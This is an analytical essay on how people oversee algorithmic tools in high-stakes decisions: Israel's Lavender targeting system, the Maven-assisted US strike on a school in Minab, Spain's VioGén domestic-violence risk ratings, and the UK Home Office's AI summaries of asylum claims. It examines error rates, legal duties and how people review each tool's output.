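The IDF's first denial is harder to accept than its later description. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. +972 obtained the footage and slides. The speaker said his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. He did not call the system Lavender, and the lecture predates the war, so it supports the officers' description of the technology but not of the reviews.

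Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment on AI advice, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote that cites a 2024 article, and their research did not cover Gaza. Both explanations can be true, because commanders who accept a 10% error rate have less reason to give reviewers more than a few seconds.

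Human Rights Watch concluded in *Gaza*, a summary of its research on the Israeli military's digital tools, that it could not document when and where the military used them or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London think tank RUSI, similarly concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems. The six officers had direct knowledge and spoke against their own institution's interest, which makes their accounts more credible. But they are anonymous, and a reader can't tell whether they worked in one targeting room or several.

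### What the reported figures imply

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and 10% of the markings were wrong, it wrongly marked 3,700 people. If the 10% error rate came from a sample of 300, the true rate could plausibly be roughly 7% to 13%, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people. These calculations use contested claims and do not establish how many people the military wrongly marked or killed.

Even those limits assume that the sample resembled the later lists. Suppose the army drew the sample when a high rating threshold marked 20,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly. If lowering the threshold then added 17,000 people with lower ratings, and 30% of them (5,100) were wrongly marked, the total would be 7,100 wrong markings. The sample was also reportedly checked for "affiliation" with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed civilians, so some people counted as correctly marked may not have been fighters.

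Measured against the roughly 2.27 million other residents, the software would look very accurate, since wrongly marking 3,700 of them is an error for about one person in 600. One marking in ten is still wrong because militants are a small share of the population.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people would take one person about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The reported check, which was for a male voice, could remove only women. If a fifth of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, reviewers could remove those 740 but would leave 2,960 men on the list. B. said that most mistakes happened because a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and the check would pass all of them.

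At 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 working days for 100 analysts. The IDF may not have been able to spare 100 analysts in the autumn of 2023, and half an hour might not be enough to establish that someone belonged to a secret organisation. Still, it seems a large army could have spent more than 20 seconds on each review, particularly for men it considered too junior to justify an expensive guided bomb.

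### The duty to verify a target

The laws of war let armed forces attack fighters but not civilians, unless the civilians take a direct part in hostilities. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one, though states disagree about how much doubt is needed. Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but both accept duties to verify targets and take precautions, and the IDF includes these duties in its targeting procedures.

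"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, and the treaty sets no minimum time. Defenders of a brief check can therefore argue that a commander can rely on work that others did earlier, and that a tested system may be more reliable than an informant, whose word armies have long accepted. One officer told +972 that in war there is no time to "incriminate every target", the army's term for building a case against someone, and that it was worth accepting some error for junior militants.

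But the check has to test whether the person is a fighter. Twenty seconds of video showing a man launching a rocket could verify a target, but 20 seconds of his voice could not, because most civilian men would pass the same check. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a reviewer who clears a flagged person after video shows that he is unarmed. The reviewer can correct the software because the video is separate evidence of whether the person is a threat.

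Testing a system on a sample does not verify that a particular person is a militant. A commander learns that about nine in ten markings are correct, but not which ones are wrong. All intelligence carries some risk of error, but a commander who knows of a 10% risk and has time to reduce it has less excuse for a mistake than a soldier under fire. The reported strikes often hit homes at night, when the suspects were not fighting. In one case an officer described, the army knew that a man was at home at 8 p.m. and bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had left with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

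Verifying the man would not have been enough for a lawful strike on his house. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF's ban on approving strikes by category would rule this out. According to +972, software estimated the number of people in a house by taking its pre-war residents and subtracting the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half had left, a house with ten pre-war residents would count as holding five people, even if three displaced families had moved in. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

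Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the military's digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risks violating the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. The IDF does not defend the 20-second check. A check like the one B. described would also break the IDF's own rules, which forbid analysts to rely solely on Lavender. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happened. The remaining legal dispute is whether statistical confidence in a system can ever replace evidence about the particular person. The treaty's wording makes that substitution hard to defend when more checking is practicable.

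### The military case for the tools

Armies have good reasons to want software that combines intelligence. Analysts in Gaza had to work through satellite images, intercepted calls, informants' reports and captured documents on armed groups with tens of thousands of members, many of them hidden among civilians. A database of all this material may help an analyst find evidence that a suspect left Hamas years ago, as well as evidence against him. The IDF argues that such tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors. In a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, the IDF claimed that the tools had minimised harm to civilians.

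According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 a team of 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. This comparison measures staff efficiency and does not show how many civilians either group misidentified.

People working without AI also make mistakes, especially when they are grieving or angry. B., who had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point is serious, but people still chose the threshold, and he said that superiors shouted at his unit for more targets. According to Wood and colleagues, decision-support systems may strengthen tendencies such as action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing.

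The IDF has published no error rates for analysts with and without the tools. A comparison would also need the number of people nominated in each case. For example, if unaided staff nominate 1,000 people and 15% are wrong, they make 150 mistakes. If software lowers the error rate to 10% but helps them nominate 37,000, they make 3,700. RUSI's commentary concludes that the Israeli military used its tools more for speed than for accuracy. A critic quoted in the NZ Herald says the army also seemed to accept more civilian deaths than before, which would have raised the toll even if the software had made no mistakes.

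### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, US forces hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab during the opening strikes on Iran, which the US military had prepared with Maven. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays a Bloomberg report on an internal Pentagon investigation. A UN fact-finding mission put the total number of dead at more than 150.

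The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. Walls and separate entrances had long divided it from the base, and satellite images showed a playground. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

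Officials familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. They also cited cuts to civilian-protection staff. They said some personnel at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, the staff expected Maven to perform a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

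The Pentagon has not released the full investigation, so these findings depend on officials' accounts to journalists. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. The reporting also does not show whether Maven first proposed the building or only carried an existing target through the process. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer treats the strike as an example of the dangers of semi-autonomous warfare. On the evidence so far, the strike looks more like the result of an old database error that people had less chance to find because the process was faster.

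A reviewer who compared Maven's output with the target database would have found that the two agreed. She needed the 2019 note or a recent image, and software could have helped her find either. Some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public maps, which might have flagged the school for a person to examine. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-check the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies. This is probably the best use of AI in targeting, because a correct alert may stop an unlawful strike, while a false one only takes up some of a reviewer's time.

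The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. Its report is not binding and is not a criminal conviction. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. By late November, nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

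### What US policy requires of commanders

Kahn and colleagues, writing in May 2026, cite Defense Department Directive 3000.09, from 2023, as the national policy on human oversight of force. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the situation. Because the policy covers weapons and Maven only makes proposals, the directive's main requirement does not directly govern how carefully anyone must review those proposals. AI companies' own limits on weapons use are set separately, by contract.

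The United States also supports a 2023 political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. The declaration is not a treaty, and it sets no standard for how much checking a target needs.

Targeting doctrine, which comes closer to the problem, has commanders decide whether to strike and requires them to distinguish military from civilian objects. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when. That may well be true of Minab too, since a person can hold final authority over a target without knowing that its file is wrong.

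Doctrine includes target vetting, a step that tests the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder reports that it is optional. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Making vetting compulsory would require enough staff to do it. At two hours per target, vetting the roughly 13,000 targets that US forces hit in the first month would take about 26,000 hours, or a month's work for about 160 people. Even then, they would catch an error like the one in Minab only if they could see the notes that analysts had left in other databases.

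## VioGén and police protection from domestic violence in Spain

Police give a Spanish woman who reports her partner for violence less protection if software rates her risk too low. This is the opposite of the reported danger with Lavender, which was a rating that was too high.

Spain's Interior Ministry has run the VioGén software since July 2007. It covers men's violence against current or former female partners and estimates how likely a man is to attack again. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 831,500 women, according to the protocol that now governs it, the Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025).

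### From a police interview to a level of protection

An officer fills in a questionnaire about the man, the woman and the violence. The version in the ministry's manual for officers, *Guía de procedimiento 2020 VPR5.0-H y VPER4.1* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), has 35 indicators. They include forced sex, the use of weapons, jealousy, the man's suicide threats and the woman's belief that he could kill her. The officer marks each one as present, absent or unknown, and should check her account against witnesses, relatives and documents.

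VioGén must then assign a risk level before the woman leaves the police station. Police have up to 72 hours to add missing information and finalise the assessment. Each level has its own compulsory measures, plus those of the levels below it.

| Level | For the woman | Concerning the man | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, a 24-hour police contact, safety advice, calls or visits | Request to hand in any licensed weapons | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
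| Medium | Interview in person, occasional random checks at home, work and the children's school | Periodic checks that he obeys court measures | Within 30 days |
| High | Discussion of moving elsewhere if police have not found him | Frequent random surveillance, request for a tracking device | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent police protection | Intensive monitoring of his movements | Within 72 hours |

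Police first reassess cases at the upper three levels within 15 days of the initial rating. They use a second form, which also covers encouraging signs, such as the man keeping his distance. If he attacks again or breaches a court order, police repeat the initial assessment.

Officers may raise the risk level if they notice signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover, but they may not lower it. Judges and prosecutors receive the initial result. According to the Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén a 31 10 2025* (2025), VioGén also generates a notice recommending a forensic assessment in the most worrying cases. But the police measures start at once. *La diligencia policial de valoración del riesgo de violencia de género* (Sánchez López, 2019) describes them as autonomous measures that grew out of the system's development.

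### A formula with fixed weights

VioGén began as a statistical formula, not machine learning. The ministry says the current system still does not learn from its results or change its cut-off points as it runs.

The H-Scale, which estimates the risk of homicide from 13 of the 35 indicators, is the best example of how such a formula works. *Intimate Partner Homicide Risk Assessment by Police in Spain* (López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues, 2021) lists its weights. The computer adds up the weights of the indicators that are present. A total of up to 3.232 is low risk, up to 12.883 is medium, and anything above that is high. VioGén uses the result to move some women to a higher risk level than the main formula gave them.

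Suppose a woman tells an officer that her husband is jealous (1.507) and controlling (1.725). The total is 3.232, just within the low range. Her sister knows that he has also threatened suicide (8.087) and has money problems (6.324). If the officer calls the sister and learns this, the total rises to 17.643, which is in the high range.

A neural network could make the same mistake from the same incomplete answers, though the mistake is easier to trace in a formula. Whether or not the software counts as AI, the woman's protection depends on who can change the rating, what they know about her and whether they have time to find out more.

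### How accurate the ratings are

*Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019) followed 7,147 complaints for 320 days. Police recorded new violence in 14.3% of the cases, more than half of it in the first three months. The questionnaire had flagged 79% of these cases (sensitivity) and left 35% of the others unflagged (specificity). For the next version of the questionnaire, López-Ossorio and colleagues report a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 34%.

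A third measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen case with new violence received a higher score than one without. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The two versions reached 0.62 and 0.64, close to the overall figure of 0.657 for this kind of tool in a meta-analysis cited by González-Álvarez and colleagues.

Among 1,000 women, of whom 150 will report new violence, the later version would flag 123 of the 150 and miss 27. It would also flag 561 of the other 850. That makes 684 flags, but only a small minority of women receive a medium rating or higher, so the study appears to have counted a "low" rating as a warning. At the time, there was a level below "low", *no apreciado* ("no risk detected"). The study could therefore have counted a woman as correctly flagged even if she received little more than advice and telephone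 numbers.

In the same paper, the main questionnaire was much worse at predicting homicide, with an AUC of 0.54, statistically indistinguishable from chance. The H-Scale reached an AUC of 0.80, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 60%.

In that test, 19% of the H-Scale's flags were correct, but the researchers had assembled a sample in which about 10% of the women had died. If about one assessed woman in 3,400 is killed, as the official totals roughly imply, only about one flag in 1,600 would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. That may still be good enough for deciding which women to phone again, but it would be a very poor basis for detaining men.

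Another weakness of the H-Scale study is how it gathered data on most of the homicide cases. Fewer than three in ten of the women killed had reported the man before. For the unreported cases, professionals filled in the questionnaire after the death, using material from fatality reviews. Such a review may uncover money problems that an officer would miss in an interview, which would exaggerate that indicator's weight. The woman's belief that the man could kill her was much rarer in the homicide cases than in the others. Women who held this belief may have been more likely to go to the police, and those who died without reporting could not be asked about it, so the difference does not show that fear makes a woman safer.

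Two of the researchers worked for the ministry office that issued the manual, and they tested the H-Scale on records held back from the same collection. *Improving police risk assessment of domestic violence* (2023) describes a stricter test of a 10-item questionnaire in the Australian Capital Territory, using more than 400 new reports from a separate period. Ideally, researchers independent of the ministry would test VioGén the same way.

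### The 95% figure and the outside audit

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, quotes officials as saying police accept VioGén's ratings about 95% of the time. Eticas (2024), a Spanish company that audits algorithms, traces the figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, so it is well supported as an older estimate but does not measure how officers use today's system.

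A low override rate is ambiguous, and more so in VioGén, because officers can raise a rating but not lower it. This rule dates from 2020 at the latest. An officer who thinks a rating is too high has to leave it unchanged, and the case counts as acceptance. A 95% acceptance rate therefore means only that officers raised 5% of the ratings, and they may have disagreed with many more.

Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit, but the ministry never accepted. In 2021 the company began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors of domestic violence. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that 80% of the women interviewed had problems with the system and only 35% knew their rating. In an article archived by the AI Incident Database, the company's head, Gemma Galdon-Clavell, said that only one in seven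 women who sought police protection in 2021 received help.

These findings are useful evidence of how women experienced the system but a weak test of its accuracy. The company reverse engineered VioGén, and Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGen System* acknowledges that the company had no access to the relevant data. If the company found interviewees largely through the foundation, they may also have had worse experiences than most women in the system. One complaint has since led to a remedy on paper, as the 2025 protocol requires police to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it.

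### What deaths after a low rating can show

According to government figures in the New York Times investigation, partners or former partners killed at least 247 women between 2007 and 2024 after police had assessed the women's risk with VioGén. In 55 of the 98 killings that a judicial review examined, VioGén had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low.

Galdon-Clavell cites such deaths as evidence against the system. They show that a low rating doesn't guarantee safety. But most women receive low ratings, so many deaths will occur among them even if the ratings are informative. Suppose VioGén rates 85,000 women low and 15,000 higher, and 56 women in the first group and 44 in the second are killed. Most victims had a low rating, but a woman in the higher group was more than four times as likely to be killed. The real difference in danger could be larger, because police protected the higher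 group more.

The number of deaths also doesn't show how well officers would have protected women without VioGén. Suppose 40 of 10,000 women will be seriously attacked unless police protect them, and police can protect 1,500. Officers working alone might protect 20 of the 40, and officers using VioGén might protect 24. The 16 attacks on women with low ratings would be seen as failures of VioGén, even though officers working alone would have failed to protect 20 women.

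To find out which method is better, the ministry could randomly assign some police stations to use VioGén and others to use structured interviews without a rating. Both groups would need the same resources for protection. Researchers would then compare serious assaults, because killings are so rare that comparing them would require an enormous trial. Nobody has established that women at the stations without ratings would be less safe, though withholding ratings may seem unethical. In a less ambitious study, officers could record their own rating before seeing VioGén's, and researchers could compare both with later violence. Protection would complicate the results, because when it prevents an attack, the high rating that led to it looks like a false alarm.

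AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes the system's performance as reasonable, but reports that it may have systematically underestimated risk. Some victims' organisations reject the idea of a low rating, because an abuser may see a police report as a challenge. This is a good argument for a higher minimum of protection, but it helps less in deciding which women should get an officer at the door when there are not enough officers for everyone.

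### What VioGén 2 changed

The new platform, VioGén 2, began operating in October 2024. Its protocol took effect in mid-2025, according to the Spanish Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The ministry abolished the *no apreciado* level and moved its cases into "low", because some women who had been rated *no apreciado* later suffered serious attacks. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* says the new model makes the algorithms more precise. All the accuracy figures above come from earlier versions, so they cannot confirm this.

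The new protocol left officers' power to raise a rating much the same and mainly reduced their discretion to end active monitoring. Under the 2020 rules, police could close a case after failing to find the woman for one month, but they must now wait three months. They could also close a case at any risk level if the woman repeatedly refused protection and no court order was in force, but they can now do so only at low or medium risk. Cases recently rated medium or above must also spend at least three months under supervision before ordinary closure. Some of these limits may come from a 2024 instruction that the new protocol absorbed.

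A low rating comes close to deciding the case by itself when police closed the case because the man went abroad and he then returns. If no court measures are in force, police generally reopen the case only if a new assessment gives a rating of medium or higher. An officer who thinks the formula has missed something must raise the rating, or the woman stays without active monitoring.

In 2026 the regional government of Madrid, the Comunidad de Madrid, reported that three of the four women killed in the region since October 2025 had been rated low risk, and it asked for a specific study and a thorough review of the questionnaires. Four deaths are too few to judge the new system, and the low level now includes women who would once have been rated *no apreciado*, so its share of deaths would rise even if nothing else changed. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system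 in cases of Gender Violence*, VioGén's official website, mentions regular meetings of a board that evaluates fatal cases. The board can find questions that officers should have asked, but it cannot tell how often the same answers precede a killing unless it also examines comparable cases that did not end in death.

### Why officers may only raise a rating

Suppose VioGén rates 100 women as high risk, and officers think 40 of them should be rated medium. The officers are right about 38 of the 40 (95%), but the other two will be seriously attacked if police reduce their protection. The one-way rule prevents this by letting officers raise ratings but not lower them.

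If the extra measures take five hours per woman each week, keeping all 40 women at a high-risk rating requires 200 hours a week, or 100 for each woman the measures save. This seems worthwhile unless those hours would prevent more attacks elsewhere, for instance through extra visits to women rated medium risk. López-Ossorio and colleagues warn that too many false positives can overstretch police resources.

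The best argument for the rule is that officers have reasons to underestimate risk, since lowering a rating may save their unit work. The ministry's manual also warns that victims often play down the danger out of fear or shame, so a calm account is poor evidence for reducing protection. Under the 2025 protocol, officers who lack the staff for a compulsory measure must notify whoever can assign more and record the problem in VioGén. This makes the shortage a manager's responsibility, whereas lowering the rating would have hidden it.

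The rule does not help a woman whose rating is too low if her officer fails to notice. Officers can also bypass the rule through their questionnaire answers. If the officer in the earlier example marks the husband's suicide threats and money problems as "unknown", the H-Scale total falls from 17.643 to 3.232 without an override. Supervisors would have to compare the answers with the evidence to catch this.

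The rule also makes a high rating close to an automated decision, because the officer supplies the answers but cannot lower the rating. That is easy to defend when the rating leads to another visit to the woman, but harder when it leads police to follow the man's movements.

A system that leads to punishment should therefore reverse the rule, letting officers lower a threat score on their own judgement but requiring new, verifiable evidence before they treat someone as more dangerous than the score suggests. If officers could only raise scores, they could add suspects on a hunch but never clear anyone. The reversed rule would also have stopped the Kentucky bail judges from overriding lower scores to the disadvantage of Black defendants. Judges could still be lenient unequally, so someone would have to monitor the reductions too.

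VioGén's ratings affect both the woman and the man in a case, so one rule cannot suit every measure. Police could keep the upward-only rule for visits, calls and patrols that protect the woman, while a judge would have to examine the evidence before police restrict or closely monitor the man.

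## AI summaries of asylum claims in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses two AI tools in asylum cases. One summarises a claimant's interview, and the other summarises information about the country the claimant fled. Neither rates the claimant or recommends a decision, so they look more like plain decision support than VioGén's risk ratings do. But every summary leaves things out, and an omission can affect whether a caseworker believes the claimant.

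### Where the tools enter a case

An asylum interview usually takes about two hours, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool turns the transcript into a short document. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the summary helps caseworkers learn about a case, or recall it, before they decide.

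The Asylum Policy Search (APS) tool is a chat assistant that searches the Home Office's notes on conditions in other countries. Caseworkers use it when preparing for interviews and writing decisions. If a claimant says that police in his city don't protect religious converts from their families, the caseworker can ask the tool about this and get a summary of the relevant notes, with references.

According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that is now several generations old.

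Caseworkers must not decide a claim from either tool alone. They have to open the full country document behind an APS answer. Norris (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that they must also read all the evidence and case notes before deciding. If they do, both tools meet the definition of decision support. The EU's AI Act would generally class such tools as high-risk, but it doesn't bind the Home Office.

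### What the pilots measured

The Home Office tested the tools in 2024 by comparing caseworkers who had them with colleagues in the same offices who did not.

| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Country information (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
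| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |

The summaries saved caseworkers 23 minutes per transcript, or 32%, cutting the time from about 72 minutes to about 49. Caseworkers logged these times themselves, and the Home Office chose offices that were available rather than representative.

Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That would be hard to reconcile with the rule that caseworkers read everything. The time saved may have a more innocent explanation. Some users described the summary as a refresher, and a caseworker who has already read a transcript may not need to reread all of it. The evaluation doesn't separate first readings from later ones, so it can't show which explanation is right.

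In the survey, 77% of ACS users said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. About six users (23%) were not fully confident in it. Some users complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript a fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple. Of the APS users who responded, 79% were confident that its answers represented the country notes accurately, and 54% said they would keep using it.

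Specialists checked every ACS summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The pilot therefore tested caseworkers who received only summaries that a specialist had approved.

The Home Office measured the quality of decisions by having reviewers assess a sample, whose size the evaluation doesn't give. The reviewers approved a similar share in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the tools neither improved nor harmed decisions. This is weak evidence for ACS as caseworkers use it now, because the worst summaries never reached the people in the test.

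The quality checks were also unreliable. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports that senior caseworkers who reviewed the specialists' assessments of decisions found only 38% satisfactory in the year to October 2025. Inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions met the quality standard in that year, against a target of 75%, while the Home Office's own figure was 62%. These results predate the general use of ACS, so it cannot have caused them, but checks this poor could easily miss a modest effect of the summaries.

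The evaluators also asked caseworkers about over-reliance, and nobody they interviewed thought a summary had influenced a decision. However, caseworkers cannot report being influenced by an omission they did not notice.

### After the rollout

All asylum caseworkers had Asylum Policy Search (APS) by July 2025, and Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) came into use on 27 April 2026. Specialists no longer check every summary. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed. In a second check of 56 summaries, 30 failed, or 15% of the 203.

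Open Rights Group contrasts these figures with the pilot's 9%, but the Home Office seems to have changed what counts as a failure. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. According to a Home Office freedom of information reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary now fails if it is not useful for orientation or scores 2 or below for consistency. Specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make the summary fail. The new failure rate could therefore exclude many of the omissions that were included in the old one.

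Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. That share assumes about 70,000 cases in four months, which is probably too many. The Home Office's *New independent appeals body to speed up removals* gives 128,000 initial decisions in a year, or about 43,000 in four months. The share also matters less than it seems, because if the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate at the first check is probably between 16% and 28%, however many summaries the tool produced. But checking a sample does not stop other bad summaries from reaching caseworkers, and 203 are too few to show whether the tool does worse with some nationalities.

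Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the tool had produced only 1,000 summaries and 15% were unfit for use, caseworkers would have had 150 to report. They seem to be either missing most of the problems or not reporting them.

Oversight of APS has weakened. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the chief inspector's office has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing next year's inspections. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations.

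Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* summarises a legal opinion the group commissioned in March 2026. The opinion concluded that failing to tell claimants about the AI is probably unlawful because it is unfair to them, and that the Home Office may breach data protection law if claimants cannot correct inaccurate summaries. The opinion doesn't bind a court, but claimants can use its arguments when they challenge a refusal.

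### A missing explanation

Karim, an invented claimant, says in his interview that police held him from 3 to 20 March for organising a strike. Forty questions later he mentions taking over a shop that spring, under a lease dated 12 March. Near the end of the transcript, on page 46, he explains that his brother signed the lease for him while he was in custody.

According to the summary, police detained Karim from 3 to 20 March, and he took over a shop under a lease dated 12 March. Both statements are accurate, so the summary would probably pass a check for consistency with the transcript, even though it leaves out the brother.

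The caseworker reads the summary first and notices that Karim could hardly have signed a lease while he was detained. She then reads the transcript, as she must, and finds both dates. By the time she reaches the mention of his brother on page 46, she has already formed a view, and it sounds to her like an excuse he thought of late. She refuses the claim, writing that his account is inconsistent and that she does not believe he was detained.

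She might have made the same mistake without the summary, but the two dates are 40 questions apart in the transcript, and the summary put them together and dropped the explanation. Requiring her to read everything did not prevent the error, because the summary had influenced how she read it.

Karim can correct the record of his interview, but the record is accurate. According to Illingworth, he never sees the summary. Turley wrote in August that claimants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI. The refusal letter gives the caseworker's reasons for disbelieving Karim, and he will probably assume that she overlooked page 46.

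Karim can appeal to a tribunal, where a judge considers the evidence afresh. He doesn't need to know about ACS to win, because his lawyer can show the judge page 46. The *AIDA country report on the United Kingdom*, published by ECRE, a European network of refugee organisations, reports that judges decided 14,117 asylum appeals in 2025 and allowed 39.5% of them. But most appellants could not find a legal aid lawyer, and without one Karim would have to find the passage himself, perhaps in a language he doesn't read.

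The Home Office's *Asylum appeals target launched for faster removals* (2026) puts the average wait for a judge's decision on an asylum appeal at 67 weeks, although the tribunal has a 24-week target for new appeals from people in asylum accommodation.

Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges may also use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the parties' evidence, but not to analyse it. If the judge's summary also left out the brother, the judge would learn about him only from Karim or the transcript.

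Even a successful appeal would not correct the tool. The judge would not know that a summary had contributed to the refusal, and Tuckett found that tribunals gave caseworkers no regular feedback on the quality of overturned decisions. If ACS tends to omit late explanations, it will keep omitting them in other claimants' cases.

The government plans to replace this route from late 2027 with a new appeals authority staffed by adjudicators. The Bill that would create the authority left the House of Commons on 18 November 2026. It includes a right of appeal to a higher tribunal. But according to an MP's note in UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill (Amendment Paper)* (2026), the Bill would stop individuals from seeking judicial review of the authority's decisions.

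### Germany's dialect software

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used AI since 2017 to help establish where claimants without identity papers come from. The software estimates a claimant's dialect from a short recording of their speech. In 2018 the office put the error rate for Arabic dialects at about 15%.

Suppose 1,000 people say they come from Syria, 960 of them truthfully, and the software is wrong about 15% of people in each group. Its results will contradict the claims of 144 truthful people and 34 of the 40 others, so only about one in five of the contradicted claims will be false. People on both sides of a border can also speak the same dialect, and a child can learn one from parents who live abroad, so even a correct result doesn't establish nationality.

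An official may give too much weight to a percentage from a computer, but the percentage at least looks like evidence that could be wrong. A claimant who knows the result can ask a linguist to listen to the recording, and a lawyer can cite the error rate. Karim's summary contains no estimate to dispute. It reads like a shorter version of his own words, so the caseworker has less reason to question it.

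### The backlog and the selection of facts

The Home Office's best argument for the tools is that delay harms claimants too. AIDA's *Regular procedure*, a page in a database on European asylum systems, puts the 2025 backlog at 64,426 initial decisions, of which 33,595 had been pending for more than six months. People with good claims spend that time not knowing whether they will be sent back to danger.

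People also overlook facts when they work without software. Tuckett's inspectors found cases in which caseworkers had recorded or assessed relevant facts poorly. A summary might have reminded them of something they had read two hours earlier. The Home Office's evaluation did not compare what ACS leaves out with what caseworkers leave out of their own notes, so the software may do better.

If the pilots were right, the tools save time, but the savings are small compared with the Home Office's staffing problems. Together, the two tools would save an hour per case, or about 64,000 hours across the whole backlog, which is a year's work for roughly 40 people. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, and keeping one in 20 of them for another year would have saved more time than the tools would.

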